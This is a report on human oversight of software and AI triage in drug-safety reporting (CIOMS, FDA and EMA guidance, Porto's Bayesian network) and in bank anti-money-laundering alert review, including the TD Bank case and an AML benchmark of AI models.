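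Wu and colleagues treat computability as a matter of degree that depends partly on how standardised the inputs are, how much error the organisation can tolerate, and what happens if the answer is wrong. Checking whether a report has the four required elements is among the most computable tasks, and judging whether the drug caused the event is among the least.

Experts call this kind of overall judgement "global introspection". The relevant evidence depends on the drug and the reaction, so a procedure written for a rash within an hour of an injection may be useless for a cancer ten years after a course of tablets. New drugs can also cause reactions that nobody has seen before, which no existing set of test cases will include.

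The second condition mostly concerns accountability, meaning whether an organisation can audit the work and explain it afterwards. This matters to a regulator whose decision may remove a drug from the market, but it does not limit what software can do. A language model can do many tasks that nobody has reduced to explicit steps. Human experts would also fail the condition, since nobody can trace each step by which a pharmacist arrives at "probable".

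The third condition is harder to get around, because developers cannot show that their software gives the right answers if experts disagree about what those are. They could partly avoid the problem by using later events as the standard. One FDA model did something similar by learning to predict which reports evaluators would include in a case series that supported a change to a drug's label. Inclusion is still a human decision, but evaluators make it with more evidence than a single report contains.

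There is little organised evidence on the subject. Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026), in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, looked for systematic or scoping reviews of AI in causality assessment and found none. Their own review was still under way when they published its protocol in July 2026. A preliminary search had produced 760 records, of which 196 looked relevant enough to read in full.

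Wu and colleagues report one preliminary result from a language model, which they asked to identify the assessable reports in a single well-documented case series. Its answers matched those of human reviewers on the clear cases, but it was overconfident about the ambiguous ones and accepted reports that the humans thought too thin to judge. In a model used as a filter, this fault would waste evaluators' time, which is better than losing informative reports. The fault would be more dangerous if the same model also judged causality, because it would draw conclusions from evidence that experts consider inadequate. One case series is too little to show how common the fault is.

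Summaries carry a similar risk, because a language model can write one that is fluent but leaves out an important clinical detail or overstates the case against the drug. Wu and colleagues therefore want organisations to test how evaluators use the output, as well as scoring the model on a benchmark.

### A pilot with two models

The same paper reports a pilot on a more modest task, finding and labelling safety-related concepts in the narratives. Human annotators had marked the concepts in about 800 FAERS reports. The researchers used 80% of the reports to train BioBERT, a small language model pre-trained on biomedical text, and tested it on the other 20%, about 160 reports. They gave the same test reports to Llama-4, a much larger general-purpose model from Meta, with written instructions but no training on the task. They then repeated the comparison on an existing set of annotated reports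 from the US vaccine database, VAERS.

| F1 score | BioBERT, trained on the task | Llama-4, instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reports (FAERS) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Vaccine reports (VAERS) | 0.53 | 0.31 |

If the annotators marked 100 concepts and the software also marked 100, an F1 of 0.54 would mean that 54 matched. The software would have missed 46 concepts and wrongly marked 46 passages. An F1 of 0.42 would mean 42 matches, 58 missed concepts and 58 wrongly marked passages.

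The scoring was sensitive to where each marked passage began and ended, which makes the results look worse than they might be in practice. If the annotators marked "acute liver failure" and the software marked only "liver failure", strict scoring would count both a miss and a false mark, although an evaluator would learn nearly the same thing from either phrase. Llama-4 invented start and end positions, misplaced the boundaries of passages, and confused one type of concept with another. Developers could avoid the invented positions by having the model quote the phrase and using ordinary software to locate it in the text, but the model would still confuse types of concept.

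The pilot compared a model trained for the task with Llama-4, which was not. Meta released Llama-4 in 2025, and it is far from the strongest model of 2026, so the result does not show what current models can do. Wu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of the value of task-specific training. They conclude that small trained models suit high-volume labelling, while large models can help prepare training data or answer evaluators' questions. This division of labour may be sensible for reasons of cost and traceability, but the pilot is weak evidence for it.

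Other cited results are more favourable to large models. In ALIGN, a language model proposes several codes from the standard medical dictionary and then evaluates them. The system chose the right code 87% to 90% of the time.

Extraction is also a task that Wu and colleagues regard as largely computable. The low scores of both models show that a particular piece of software can do a task poorly even when the task meets the three conditions.

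### Porto's model of an expert

The Porto Pharmacovigilance Centre, a regional centre in Portugal, has used software since 2018 to assess whether drugs caused the suspected reactions reported to it. Its pharmacists and doctors grade each report on a World Health Organization scale that runs from "certain" (which Porto calls "definitive") down to "unlikely". Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review*, describe the centre's experience with a Bayesian network that predicts these grades. Some of them work at the centre, so this is largely its own account.

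A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, together with the probabilities that connect them. The variables in Porto's network include the suspected drug, features of the reaction, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. Experts defined the structure, and the centre drew on more than 12 years of its reports and expert assessments.

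Each fact that a user enters changes the probability of each grade. Suppose the reaction ended after the patient stopped taking the drug in 90% of past cases graded "probable" and in 30% of those graded "possible". Entering that fact would triple the odds of "probable" relative to "possible". Anyone can inspect these numbers, which makes the network much easier to audit than a large language model.

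In one real case, a pharmacist reported that a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic. The hives lasted a day, and he recovered after stopping the drug and taking a steroid. He was also taking paracetamol and had no known history of drug reactions. The network gave an 83.15% probability that the expert assessor would grade the case "probable".

That is a prediction about the expert, not a direct judgement of whether ciprofloxacin caused the hives. Predicting an expert's grade comes much closer to meeting the conditions for a computable task, because the centre can compare each prediction with the expert's actual grade. But the network also learns the expert's biases, as Algarvio and colleagues acknowledge. Going by the FDA's figures, another expert might have graded a quarter of the cases differently, and a high score in Porto would not reveal that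 disagreement.

The centre reports a positive predictive value (precision) of 71.4% for "definitive" and 87.3% for "probable". It also reports that the network's errors were always conservative, with the predicted grade one level below the expert's. These claims are hard to reconcile because "definitive" is the highest grade. Whenever the network wrongly predicted it, the expert must have chosen a lower grade, so the error was not conservative. The figures would make sense if they were sensitivities, meaning the share of the expert's "definitive" and "probable" cases that the network identified. Either way, the claim that the network's errors are always conservative needs checking before anyone relies on it.

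Another limitation is that the centre has not updated the network since 2018, so it includes no data from the surge of reports during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign in 2021, many of which came from patients instead of health professionals. Users also need training to enter the data and interpret the result.

*Automatic assessment of adverse drug reaction reports with interactive visual exploration* describes a model that also learns from experts' causality ratings, but uses its predictions to produce a warning signal for filtering large numbers of reports. Experts then explore the reports on screen and select those that deserve attention. This model influences which reports the experts examine, whereas the one in Porto suggests a grade for a report that the centre is already handling.

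Officially, the network provides a preliminary assessment and Porto's experts make the final judgement. The network has reduced processing times from days to hours. However, the centre introduced it partly to keep assessments on schedule when experts are busy or unavailable, and Algarvio and colleagues do not explain whether an expert later confirms the grades it produces at those times. If nobody does, its causality grade is final in those cases. FDA evaluators still assess causality themselves and have so far declined to let a predicted grade replace their reading of the report.

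## What medicines regulators and the CIOMS report ask of human oversight

The CIOMS report of 4 December 2025 describes how people should oversee AI in drug safety. For example, if the Porto centre lets its network's grades stand without an expert's confirmation, CIOMS would expect it to justify that with a risk assessment. The report has no legal force. Drug companies are legally responsible for reporting side effects whatever software they use, but the laws don't specify how accurate the software must be.

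### Who wrote the CIOMS report

The World Health Organization and UNESCO founded CIOMS in 1949 as a non-profit, non-governmental organisation. It now has 41 member organisations (Durand, 2025, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*). Julie Durand of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) helped write the working group's report. The group's other members came from regulators, drug companies, universities and non-commercial research organisations.

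According to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the group first met in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. It decided that detailed instructions would soon be out of date, so it organised the report around seven general principles, including human oversight. In 2025 it released a draft for public comment and received more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations.

The report is therefore a consensus between regulators and the companies they regulate. Andrew Bate, who co-wrote the article on black swans, was on the editorial team with Durand. The authors speak only for themselves, so a regulator's participation does not make the report its policy. A company that ignores the report breaks no law, though an inspector who has read it may well ask the questions it raises.

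### When a company may leave people out

CIOMS states that, as a rule, "some level of human oversight is always required". But it allows a company to run a process with nobody in or on the loop if a risk assessment supports this and the company has taken steps to limit the risk. The two statements are compatible if managers still oversee the system as a whole and can switch it off.

The rule is fairly easy to satisfy, because someone who checks samples counts as "on the loop". A company can let a filter close messages unread, have a person check a sample of them, and not need the exception. It would still have to assess the risk, because CIOMS wants an assessment for every AI system, but it would not have to justify having no human reviewers.

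The assessment covers the technology, the step at which the company uses it, how much the decision depends on its output, and how likely, harmful and detectable its errors are. CIOMS says patients are unlikely to suffer if software misses some duplicates in a very large database, but a company's delay in noticing a very serious reaction to a very widely used medicine, though rare, could have dramatic consequences. CIOMS also advises particular caution with generative AI, because its errors can be convincing enough to deceive the person checking them.

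Partly for this reason, CIOMS does not treat human review as a guarantee of accurate output. It assumes that people and algorithms both make mistakes. When software supports a human decision, CIOMS asks companies to test the person and the software together, but it notes that people in drug safety have little experience with such studies. The studies are hard to design because reviewers differ in skill and experts can't judge a well-known past drug risk as though they had never heard of it.

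Companies must consider adding a manual step in which a person fully controls the final output when software does worse than people at a task, when the risk is unacceptably high, or when cases are complex or ambiguous.

### Heavy checking at launch, lighter checking later

Before launch, a company chooses how to measure the software's performance and what results it will accept, taking into account how well people do the same task. A drug safety expert typically becomes accountable for the software's results at this point. Just after launch, people check a high percentage of the output. If the results stay within the accepted limits and experts find few problems in their samples, the company can gradually check less often, in fewer cases, or in less depth.

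Lighter checking also makes later faults harder to detect. Suppose a seriousness detector labels 1,000 reports a month as non-serious. At launch, staff read all of them and find that 10 are serious. After six months of steady results, they read only a random 50 each month. Then reports start to arrive through a new patient app, whose wording the software handles badly, and the number of missed serious reports rises to 30 a month.

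Under full review, staff would notice the increase within a month. With a sample of 50, they have about a 21% chance of seeing no missed reports in a bad month and about a 40% chance of seeing at least one in a normal month, so a single month's sample is weak evidence of whether the software has deteriorated. A sample of 300 would contain on average three missed reports in a normal month and nine in a bad one. That difference is much easier to detect, but staff would have to do six times as much reading.

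Once the company discovers the fault, it can return to full review. CIOMS says this may last until performance is back within the accepted limits, or indefinitely. The company can also retrain the model on recent or difficult examples, or retire it if fixing it would cost too much.

If the fault went unnoticed for three months, the detector mislabelled about 90 serious reports, and many of those due at a regulator within 15 days are already late. Reading only the new reports would not find these errors, so the company would also have to reread the earlier ones.

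Full review also needs staff, who in this example would suddenly have to read 1,000 reports a month instead of 50. CIOMS expects automation to shrink the drug safety workforce and perhaps leave it less experienced, and it says companies may struggle to predict how many people they need. It asks companies to include important AI systems in their business continuity plans. Such a plan would have to name people who can still read the reports, because a company can't quickly replace reviewers it has let go.

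Someone must also decide when to reduce the checks. CIOMS recommends a governance body with members from different departments, and wants governance to be independent of the business case for the software. But it also wants the project's managers or sponsors on that body to ensure oversight gets enough money and staff, and they may have promised savings that depend on less human review. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by giving them a say on resources but no vote on how much to check.

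### Checks after each change

A model that passed its tests may later perform differently because the vendor has updated it, the medical dictionary has new codes, or the company has begun to use it for vaccines as well as medicines. CIOMS asks the company to put any change through the same governance as the original launch and to concentrate human checks on whatever changed.

Targeted checks find problems much faster than random ones. Suppose an update affects only reports in Portuguese, which make up 2% of the total, and the software mislabels 10% of them. A random sample of 200 reports from the whole intake has about a 33% chance of including at least one of these errors, while a sample of 30 Portuguese reports has about a 96% chance.

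This works only if the company knows what the change affects, which may be unclear when a vendor replaces a general-purpose language model. CIOMS also suggests keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and running them after every change. That can reveal an unexpected effect on another part of the work if the set includes suitable cases.

Bryant (2026), who manages AI products at the drug safety software company ArisGlobal, likewise argues that developers must demonstrate an AI system's trustworthiness again with each version, update and year of use. Bryant takes this position even though the testing adds to the cost of the company's products.

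For planned changes, CIOMS points to a method that the US, Canadian and British regulators developed for medical devices. The developer writes down in advance what it intends to change, how it will test the change, and what benefits and risks it expects. A drug company could agree on retraining rules in the same way, before anyone is under pressure to release an update.

### Keeping reviewers alert

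The CIOMS report warns that people may trust software too much, especially if it did well in validation, and this can make their review worse. It recommends training staff to evaluate the output critically and telling them where the software is known to be weak. The software can also show a confidence level for each answer. Reviewers need permission to challenge the output, but should remember that a surprising one may be correct.

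It also suggests adding simulated false positives to the software's outputs in a training environment and having staff find them. For example, a trainee might see a message flagged as an adverse event when the patient had only asked about the dose.

For triage, it would make sense to plant false negatives too, which the CIOMS example does not mention. A trainer could label the pharmacist's email about the fainting woman "non-serious" and see who finds the two nights in hospital. Rejecting a false flag is a different skill from noticing something the software left out, and missing an omission is the mistake that delays a report. If the company uses a filter, the people who audit its closed cases need the same exercise. Experiments would be needed to find out whether planted errors make people more careful in live work.

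### The FDA's risk matrix

How much of this checking a system needs depends on its risk. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), proposes a way to rate that risk. It covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes software that only makes a company's internal work more efficient and does not affect patient safety.

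Software that sorts side-effect reports would usually fall within the draft's scope. The FDA lists identifying, evaluating and processing such reports among its examples of AI use, and a missed report can affect patient safety.

The company first defines the question that the model will help to answer and the model's exact role. It then rates two factors separately:

- **Model influence** is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence.
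- **Decision consequence** is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong, taking into account both severity and probability. The company rates this without regard to how it uses the model.

Model risk rises with the model's influence on a decision and with the consequences of a wrong decision. In the FDA's first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by other means. A wrong volume could still cause serious medication errors, but the separate measurements reduce the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

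Neither example involves triage. The last three rows of the table extend the matrix to the triage of reports about a medicine that could have dangerous side effects.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends trial participants home | High | High | High |
| Checks vials, with separate sample tests | Low | High | Medium |
| Filter: closes messages that seem to contain no adverse event | High | High | High |
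| Ranking: staff read every report in full | Low | High | Medium |
| Ranking: staff only glance at low-ranked reports | High | High | High |

The consequence is the same for the filter and the ranking, because missing a dangerous reaction does equal harm in either design, so they differ only in influence. The last two rows describe the same software and written procedure, so a company that rates its ranking from the procedure alone could arrive at "medium" when the true risk is high. To rate it properly, the company would have to find out how its staff read the low-ranked reports.

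A company that audits a sample of the messages its filter closed has a weaker case for a "medium" than the manufacturer that tests a sample of vials. Vials from one batch come off the same production line, so testing a few reveals a lot about the rest. Messages from patients differ, so reading 50 harmless ones does not show that the next one is harmless. The manufacturer can also hold back a batch until the tests are complete, whereas an audit may take place weeks after the filter closed a message.

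Another advantage of the vial test is that the person measuring the volume need not know what the model concluded. A reviewer who sees the label "non-serious" before opening a report provides less independent evidence. Companies could get closer to the FDA's example by hiding the label from some reviewers.

For models rated high-risk, the FDA recommends stricter acceptance criteria and may ask for much more detail about the model, its data and its testing.

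### Who answers for a missed report

In the EU, Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires the marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell the medicine, to run a pharmacovigilance system and to have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" permanently available. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for establishing and maintaining the system.

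Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 also requires the company to give the qualified person enough authority to influence its safety work and quality controls. A qualified person who learns of a new triage filter only after an IT department has installed it has had no influence over which reports people will read. Appointing a qualified person does not relieve the company of its own responsibility.

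The EU's good pharmacovigilance practices explain how companies should meet these duties, combining legal requirements with recommendations. They treat the collection and handling of side-effect reports as a critical process, and CIOMS stresses that companies must comply whether or not they use AI. CIOMS advises companies in the EU to declare their AI components in a document such as the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes a company's whole safety system. It expects inspectors to ask more often about AI performance figures and governance.

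In the US, companies do not generally submit their case-processing procedures to the FDA. They keep the documents and provide them on request, for example during an inspection. The FDA says companies remain responsible for safety monitoring and reporting "regardless of the technology utilized".

A company can't pass this responsibility to its software or to the vendor. CIOMS states that AI systems cannot be accountable, and that a contractor may carry out oversight only under appropriate supervision. If a serious report such as the pharmacist's reaches a regulator months late, the company answers for it, whether the vendor's software left out the hospital stay or a physician signed an incomplete summary.

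The EU AI Act may add further duties, including human oversight requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. CIOMS advises companies to assess each system individually, with legal advice where needed, and does not say that drug safety software is high-risk.

### What the agencies have said about AI

The EMA finalised a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. According to CIOMS's summary, the agency says AI models may be built and used more flexibly in drug safety than in other areas, for instance to score the severity of reports. The company must still validate the models, monitor and document their performance, and include them in its pharmacovigilance system. The EMA uses the term "high patient risk" for AI that affects patient safety, which seems to cover a filter for side-effect reports. The agency plans further guidance, including on drug safety.

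The US health department's guidance library still lists the FDA's guidance as a draft, and Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, also described it as a draft in February 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. A later version of the guidance may have a different title, because the FDA (2026) now uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order.

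Even if finalised, the draft would be only a recommendation, like other FDA guidance of this kind, and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law. Companies that want the agency's view of a particular tool can also approach its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which has discussed AI and other new methods with industry since June 2024.

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA issued common principles for the use of AI in medicines. RAPS's *DIA* reports that officials from both agencies say international collaboration is influencing their AI policies. Shared principles could help a company run one oversight process for both markets, but the reporting rules remain separate, so the same labelling error can make a report late in the US but not in the EU.

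### The threshold is the company's choice

The CIOMS report, the EMA's reflection paper and the FDA's draft all ask companies to match their controls to the risk. None of them specifies a minimum sensitivity for a seriousness detector, how many closed cases to sample, how long full review should last after launch, or how many missed reports should restart full review. Each company sets these numbers itself, and a regulator may see them only at an inspection.

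A single limit would be too strict for some medicines or too lax for others, because a missed report about a new cancer drug may matter far more than one about a skin cream that millions of people have used for decades. But the company that chooses the limit also pays for the reviewers, so it gains from a lenient one.

Comparing software with human performance gives a company some guidance, but the result depends on how good its staff were. If they missed 3% of serious reports, software that misses 3% would match them, even if staff at another company missed only 1%.

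Canada has a more specific requirement: federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. According to CIOMS, the assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. The risk rating therefore depends less on the judgement of the people who want the system, but the assessment still does not set an acceptable error rate.

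The reporting laws do not set an acceptable miss rate either. The US 15-day rule makes no allowance for a small percentage of misses. If a company receives 5,000 reports a year that fall under the rule and accepts a detector with 98% sensitivity, it should expect the detector to mislabel about 100 of them. Unless someone corrects those labels in time, the reports will be late, even though the detector met the company's own criteria.

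## How banks sort money-laundering and sanctions alerts

A bank has to search its own transactions for money laundering, whereas drug companies learn of most harmful reactions from patients and doctors. A large bank has far too many transactions for people to read, so software flags some of them for staff to investigate.

### From an alert to a report

US banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), FinCEN's order against TD Bank, summarises the duty. A bank must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve criminal money, are meant to evade the reporting rules, or have no lawful purpose that the bank can see. It generally has 30 days to file a report after first detecting the relevant facts. The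 30-day period may therefore never begin for a transaction that nobody notices, though FinCEN can still penalise the bank for not monitoring it.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, divides the work into five components: identifying unusual activity, managing the resulting alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and monitoring activity that continues afterwards. Most of this section concerns the first two, where software does most of the sorting. Alerts can also come from a cashier who notices something odd or from a police inquiry about a customer.

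One of TD Bank's rules flagged any personal account that received at least two wires or transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. Suppose a nurse receives $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Thursday. The rule flags the account, and a first-line analyst checks the nurse's file, any earlier alerts and the senders. If the nurse has just sold a car and the amounts fit, the analyst closes the alert. If the money was sent to another country on Friday and the nurse has no known connection there, the analyst escalates the alert to an investigator.

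Sanction Scanner, which sells screening software, says in its anti-money-laundering (AML) guide, *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, that the first review of an alert usually takes five to ten minutes and the investigation two to eight hours. If the investigator finds the activity suspicious, the bank's compliance officer reads the written findings and decides whether to file a report. The bank may also monitor the customer more closely or close the account.

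Reviewing 10,000 alerts at seven and a half minutes each takes 1,250 hours. If analysts escalate one in ten and each investigation takes five hours, the investigations take another 5,000 hours. A bank can therefore save more money by reducing escalations than by speeding up initial reviews, but any tool that reduces escalations will look successful unless someone checks the alerts it stopped escalating.

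Such a check is easier if the analyst wrote down why the alert was closed. Under the FFIEC manual, examiners check whether banks have procedures for documenting decisions not to report. But in October 2025, US regulators said that no rule requires this documentation, and that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to document their decisions (NCUA, 2025). The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the manual now conflicts with this guidance. A bank that stops recording its reasons saves some time, but an auditor who later reopens a closed case will have to redo the work to find out whether the analyst was right.

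### When a name matches a sanctions list

Sanctions forbid banks from dealing with certain people, companies and governments. The Office of Foreign Assets Control administers US sanctions, and US examiners treat them alongside money laundering, as the title of the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) indicates. But banks triage sanctions alerts differently from money-laundering alerts.

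A money-laundering alert usually concerns money that has already moved, so the analyst can take days over it without delaying anyone's payment. Sanctions screening compares the names in a payment with a list before the bank releases the money. If a name is close enough to one on the list, the bank may hold the payment until someone has established whether both names refer to the same person. A false positive delays an innocent customer's rent or salary, while a false negative lets a prohibited payment through.

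A simple way to measure the similarity of two names is to count the letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer name, including the space, and subtract the result from one. For example, a bank might hold any payment with a name at least 85% similar to "Aleksandr Morozov", an invented entry on a sanctions list.

| Name in the payment | Who it is | Edits | Similarity | Result |
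|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Morozov | The listed man, spelled differently | 3 | 82% | Payment goes through |
| Aleksandra Morozova | An unrelated woman | 2 | 89% | Payment held |
| Aleksandr Morozov | An unrelated man with the same name | 0 | 100% | Payment held |

All three results are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 80% would catch the listed man, but it would also hold many more payments to other people. Commercial products use better methods, including tables of alternative spellings, but comparing names alone cannot distinguish two people with the same name, so the reviewer also needs a date of birth, a nationality or an address.

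With those details, a reviewer can often settle the match. If the listed man was born in 1951 and the payee in 1998, they are different people. Checking a name match is much closer to what the FDA researchers call a computable task than reviewing a money-laundering alert is, because it has a defined question and a checkable answer. Whether the nurse's transfers are suspicious depends on what counts as a reasonable explanation. Automatic closure is therefore easier to justify for a name match with conflicting dates of birth than for an unusual pattern of payments, provided the dates in both records are correct.

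### How many alerts are false positives

The usual claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives comes mostly from companies that sell software to reduce them. Sayari, for example, gives 90–95% for screening systems, while Kumo's *Anti-Money Laundering with ML* gives 95–99% for transaction monitoring. Sayari also gives a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 0.75%, which, taken literally, would mean more than 99% of alerts are noise. The range from 90% to 99% is wide, from one useful alert in ten to one in a hundred.

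Part of the disagreement over false-positive rates may come from counting different things. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts. Its first-line analysts close 850, its investigators close another 100, and it reports the remaining 50. The bank could give its false-positive rate as 85%, counting only the alerts its first-line analysts closed, or as 95%, counting every alert that did not lead to a report. The 50 reports record only suspicions, and some will concern innocent customers.

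Both counts are also accurate only if the staff were right. FinCEN found that TD Bank investigators closed alerts on a group of precious-metals companies when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", despite other warning signs such as excessive cash. They reasoned that two businesses in the same trade had an ordinary reason to pay each other. These alerts would have counted as false positives in the bank's statistics.

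A sound estimate would need independent investigators to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, using a stated definition of "false". Even then, it would apply only to one bank with one set of thresholds, since any bank can lower its rate of false alerts by raising the thresholds until only the most blatant activity produces an alert. The vendors' figures are plausible as a rough sign that most alerts lead nowhere, but a bank can't use them to judge how well its own system works.

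### Scores and automatic closure

Banks score both customers and alerts. A customer's risk rating, based on factors such as occupation, products and countries, helps determine how closely the bank watches the account. An alert score estimates how likely an alert is to need action.

A simple alert score updates odds, as the Porto centre's network for side-effect reports does. Suppose 5% of a bank's alerts need action, so the odds are 1 to 19. Among past alerts, the money left the account within a day in 60% of those that needed action and 12% of the others. If the same happens in a new alert, its odds rise fivefold to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. If instead the money came from the customer's long-standing employer, which was true of 5% of the alerts that needed action and 50% of the others, the odds fall to 1 to 190, or about 0.5%.

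The bank could use these scores to rank the alerts, so that analysts read the higher-scoring ones first. It could also set the software to close every alert that scores below 1%. If the software closed 4,000 alerts a month with an average score of 0.5%, the bank should expect about 20 of them to have needed action.

That estimate is reliable only if the scores are, and the software usually learns to score alerts from past analysts' decisions. If those analysts closed alerts that mentioned "jewels", the software will associate the word with low risk and give such alerts low scores. The bank will then close them automatically, before a more sceptical analyst can review them and disagree.

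### Testing above and below the threshold

A bank can check a threshold by sampling cases on both sides of it. For the $10,000 rule, the bank picks accounts that received between $8,000 and $10,000 in five days without producing an alert, and has investigators examine them as if they had produced one. It also picks alerts on totals between $10,000 and $12,000 and counts how many proved useful.

Suppose investigators examine 300 accounts that fall between $8,000 and the current alert threshold, and find six that the bank should have reported. If 15,000 accounts a year fall in that range, the rule misses about 300 reportable cases there. Lowering the threshold to $8,000 would catch them but add 50 alerts for each one. If none of the 300 accounts needed a report and few of the alerts just above the threshold did, the bank could consider raising the threshold instead.

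The same method works for automatic closure, by sampling alerts just below the closing score instead of payments just below $10,000. Mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue would help, because investigators wouldn't know which ones the software had closed.

Banks have an incentive to test only above the line, because reviewers have already read those cases and any resulting change will reduce the workload. TD Bank did roughly this. FinCEN found that the bank's early tests focused on how many alerts led to reports and on moving thresholds to reduce false positives, with limited attention to what the rules missed. Internal validators judged the methods statistically inadequate in 2015, and in 2017 validators asked for attention to capturing true positives as well as avoiding false ones.

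Below-the-line tests are limited too, because they cover only transactions near the threshold of an existing rule. They can't find suspicious activity in transactions to which no rule applies.

### The transactions TD Bank never monitored

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme and to fail to file accurate reports of large cash transactions. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* states that the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

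TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion under its plea. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had failed to file suspicious activity reports on about $1.5 billion of transactions. The bank admits the facts in its plea but neither admits nor denies FinCEN's other findings.

If $18.3 trillion was 92% of the total, the software examined the other 8%, about $1.6 trillion. If criminal money had been spread evenly across all transactions, perfect rules and investigators would have caught only 8% of it. It was surely not spread evenly, so the maximum share they could have caught is unknown.

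The gap arose because monitoring software selects transactions by their codes, and a rule can't examine a type of payment that has no suitable code. TD Bank lacked the codes to monitor 98% of its domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers between US banks that carry wages, bills and many payments from apps such as Venmo. It also monitored almost no cheques. Employees proposed a rule for domestic ACH payments in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. Later internal assessments recorded ACH payments as covered because the software examined the small share that crossed borders. Nobody traced sample transactions through the system to see which ones it examined.

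Some monitoring rules covered transactions that could rarely trigger them. TD Bank launched Zelle, a phone payment service, in 2017, and in 2020 added it to rules designed for wires, including the $10,000 rule described above. But Zelle customers could send at most $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. To reach the threshold alone, a sender would have had to send the daily maximum four times within five business days, using up the 30-day limit. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. It handled about 300 million Zelle transactions between 2017 and 2023, worth more than $75 billion.

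Other rules had fallen out of use. In 2011 managers "paused" a rule on large cash deposits into business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. FinCEN calculated that the rule would have produced more than 150 alerts on the precious-metals companies. When the software did produce alerts on these companies, investigators closed some of them because of the word "jewels".

Employees noticed activity that the software missed. In 2021 an analyst following up a colleague's referral found signs of human trafficking in accounts that used Zelle and similar services, though no automated alert had flagged the activity. Branch staff also repeatedly reported a network that brought in huge amounts of cash. A manager in the investigations unit told them to stop sending referrals about it for six months because an investigation was already under way, and some employees concluded that the activity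 must be acceptable. The network moved more than $400 million through the bank. The bank discouraged staff referrals, which are one of the few ways a case can reach an investigator when the filter misses it.

TD Bank's managers limited the alerts that reached investigators to fit the available staff, largely because of cost. In 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts. When staff reviewed the rules on high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives, so staff could remove countries but not add them. Adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machines would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. Under the FFIEC manual, banks should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to the staff they have.

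No AI model was responsible for this. The case can also support automation, because a bank that could review alerts cheaply would have less reason to suppress them. TD Bank estimated that a planned monitoring system covering far more transactions would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff as its old one. Software that could reliably do the first-line work might have made that coverage affordable.

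### L1 AML Bench

In December 2026, Bretton AI, which sells such software and services to banks, released L1 AML Bench, a test made up of 79 first-line investigations ("L1" means level 1). The company gave the test to 14 AI models. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 43% of the cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 34% and 33%.

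To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate record that the bank could defend. Across all the models, the decision matched the human analysts' in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of all attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation.

The second requirement is demanding but reasonable. An investigator who receives an escalated case starts from the record, and an invented transaction in it could misdirect the investigation. A poor record also suggests that a model may have reached the right answer for a bad reason and will get the next case wrong. But a bank that wanted only a ranking of its alerts would care more about the 65% than the 28%, because analysts would still read every case and write their own records.

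Whether 65% is a good score depends on the mix of cases. If the analysts had closed two-thirds of the 79 cases, a program that closed everything would have matched them about 67% of the time. The direction of the errors is more informative. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity. In first-line review, a wrong escalation takes up a few hours of an investigator's time, while a missed one usually ends the case.

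For 11 of the models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than errors about the data. These models could find the warning signs and still clear the case. Giving them better access to customer records would not fix these errors. A bank could instead have the software list the warning signs and send every case that has one to a person, but this would lose much of the saving, since most alerts exist because something looked unusual.

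On cases with ten or more counterparties (the other parties to a customer's transactions), the average pass rate fell to 13%. Software can count counterparties, so a bank could easily route those cases to people. Launderers often spread money over many accounts to make it harder to follow, so these may be some of the cases that matter most.

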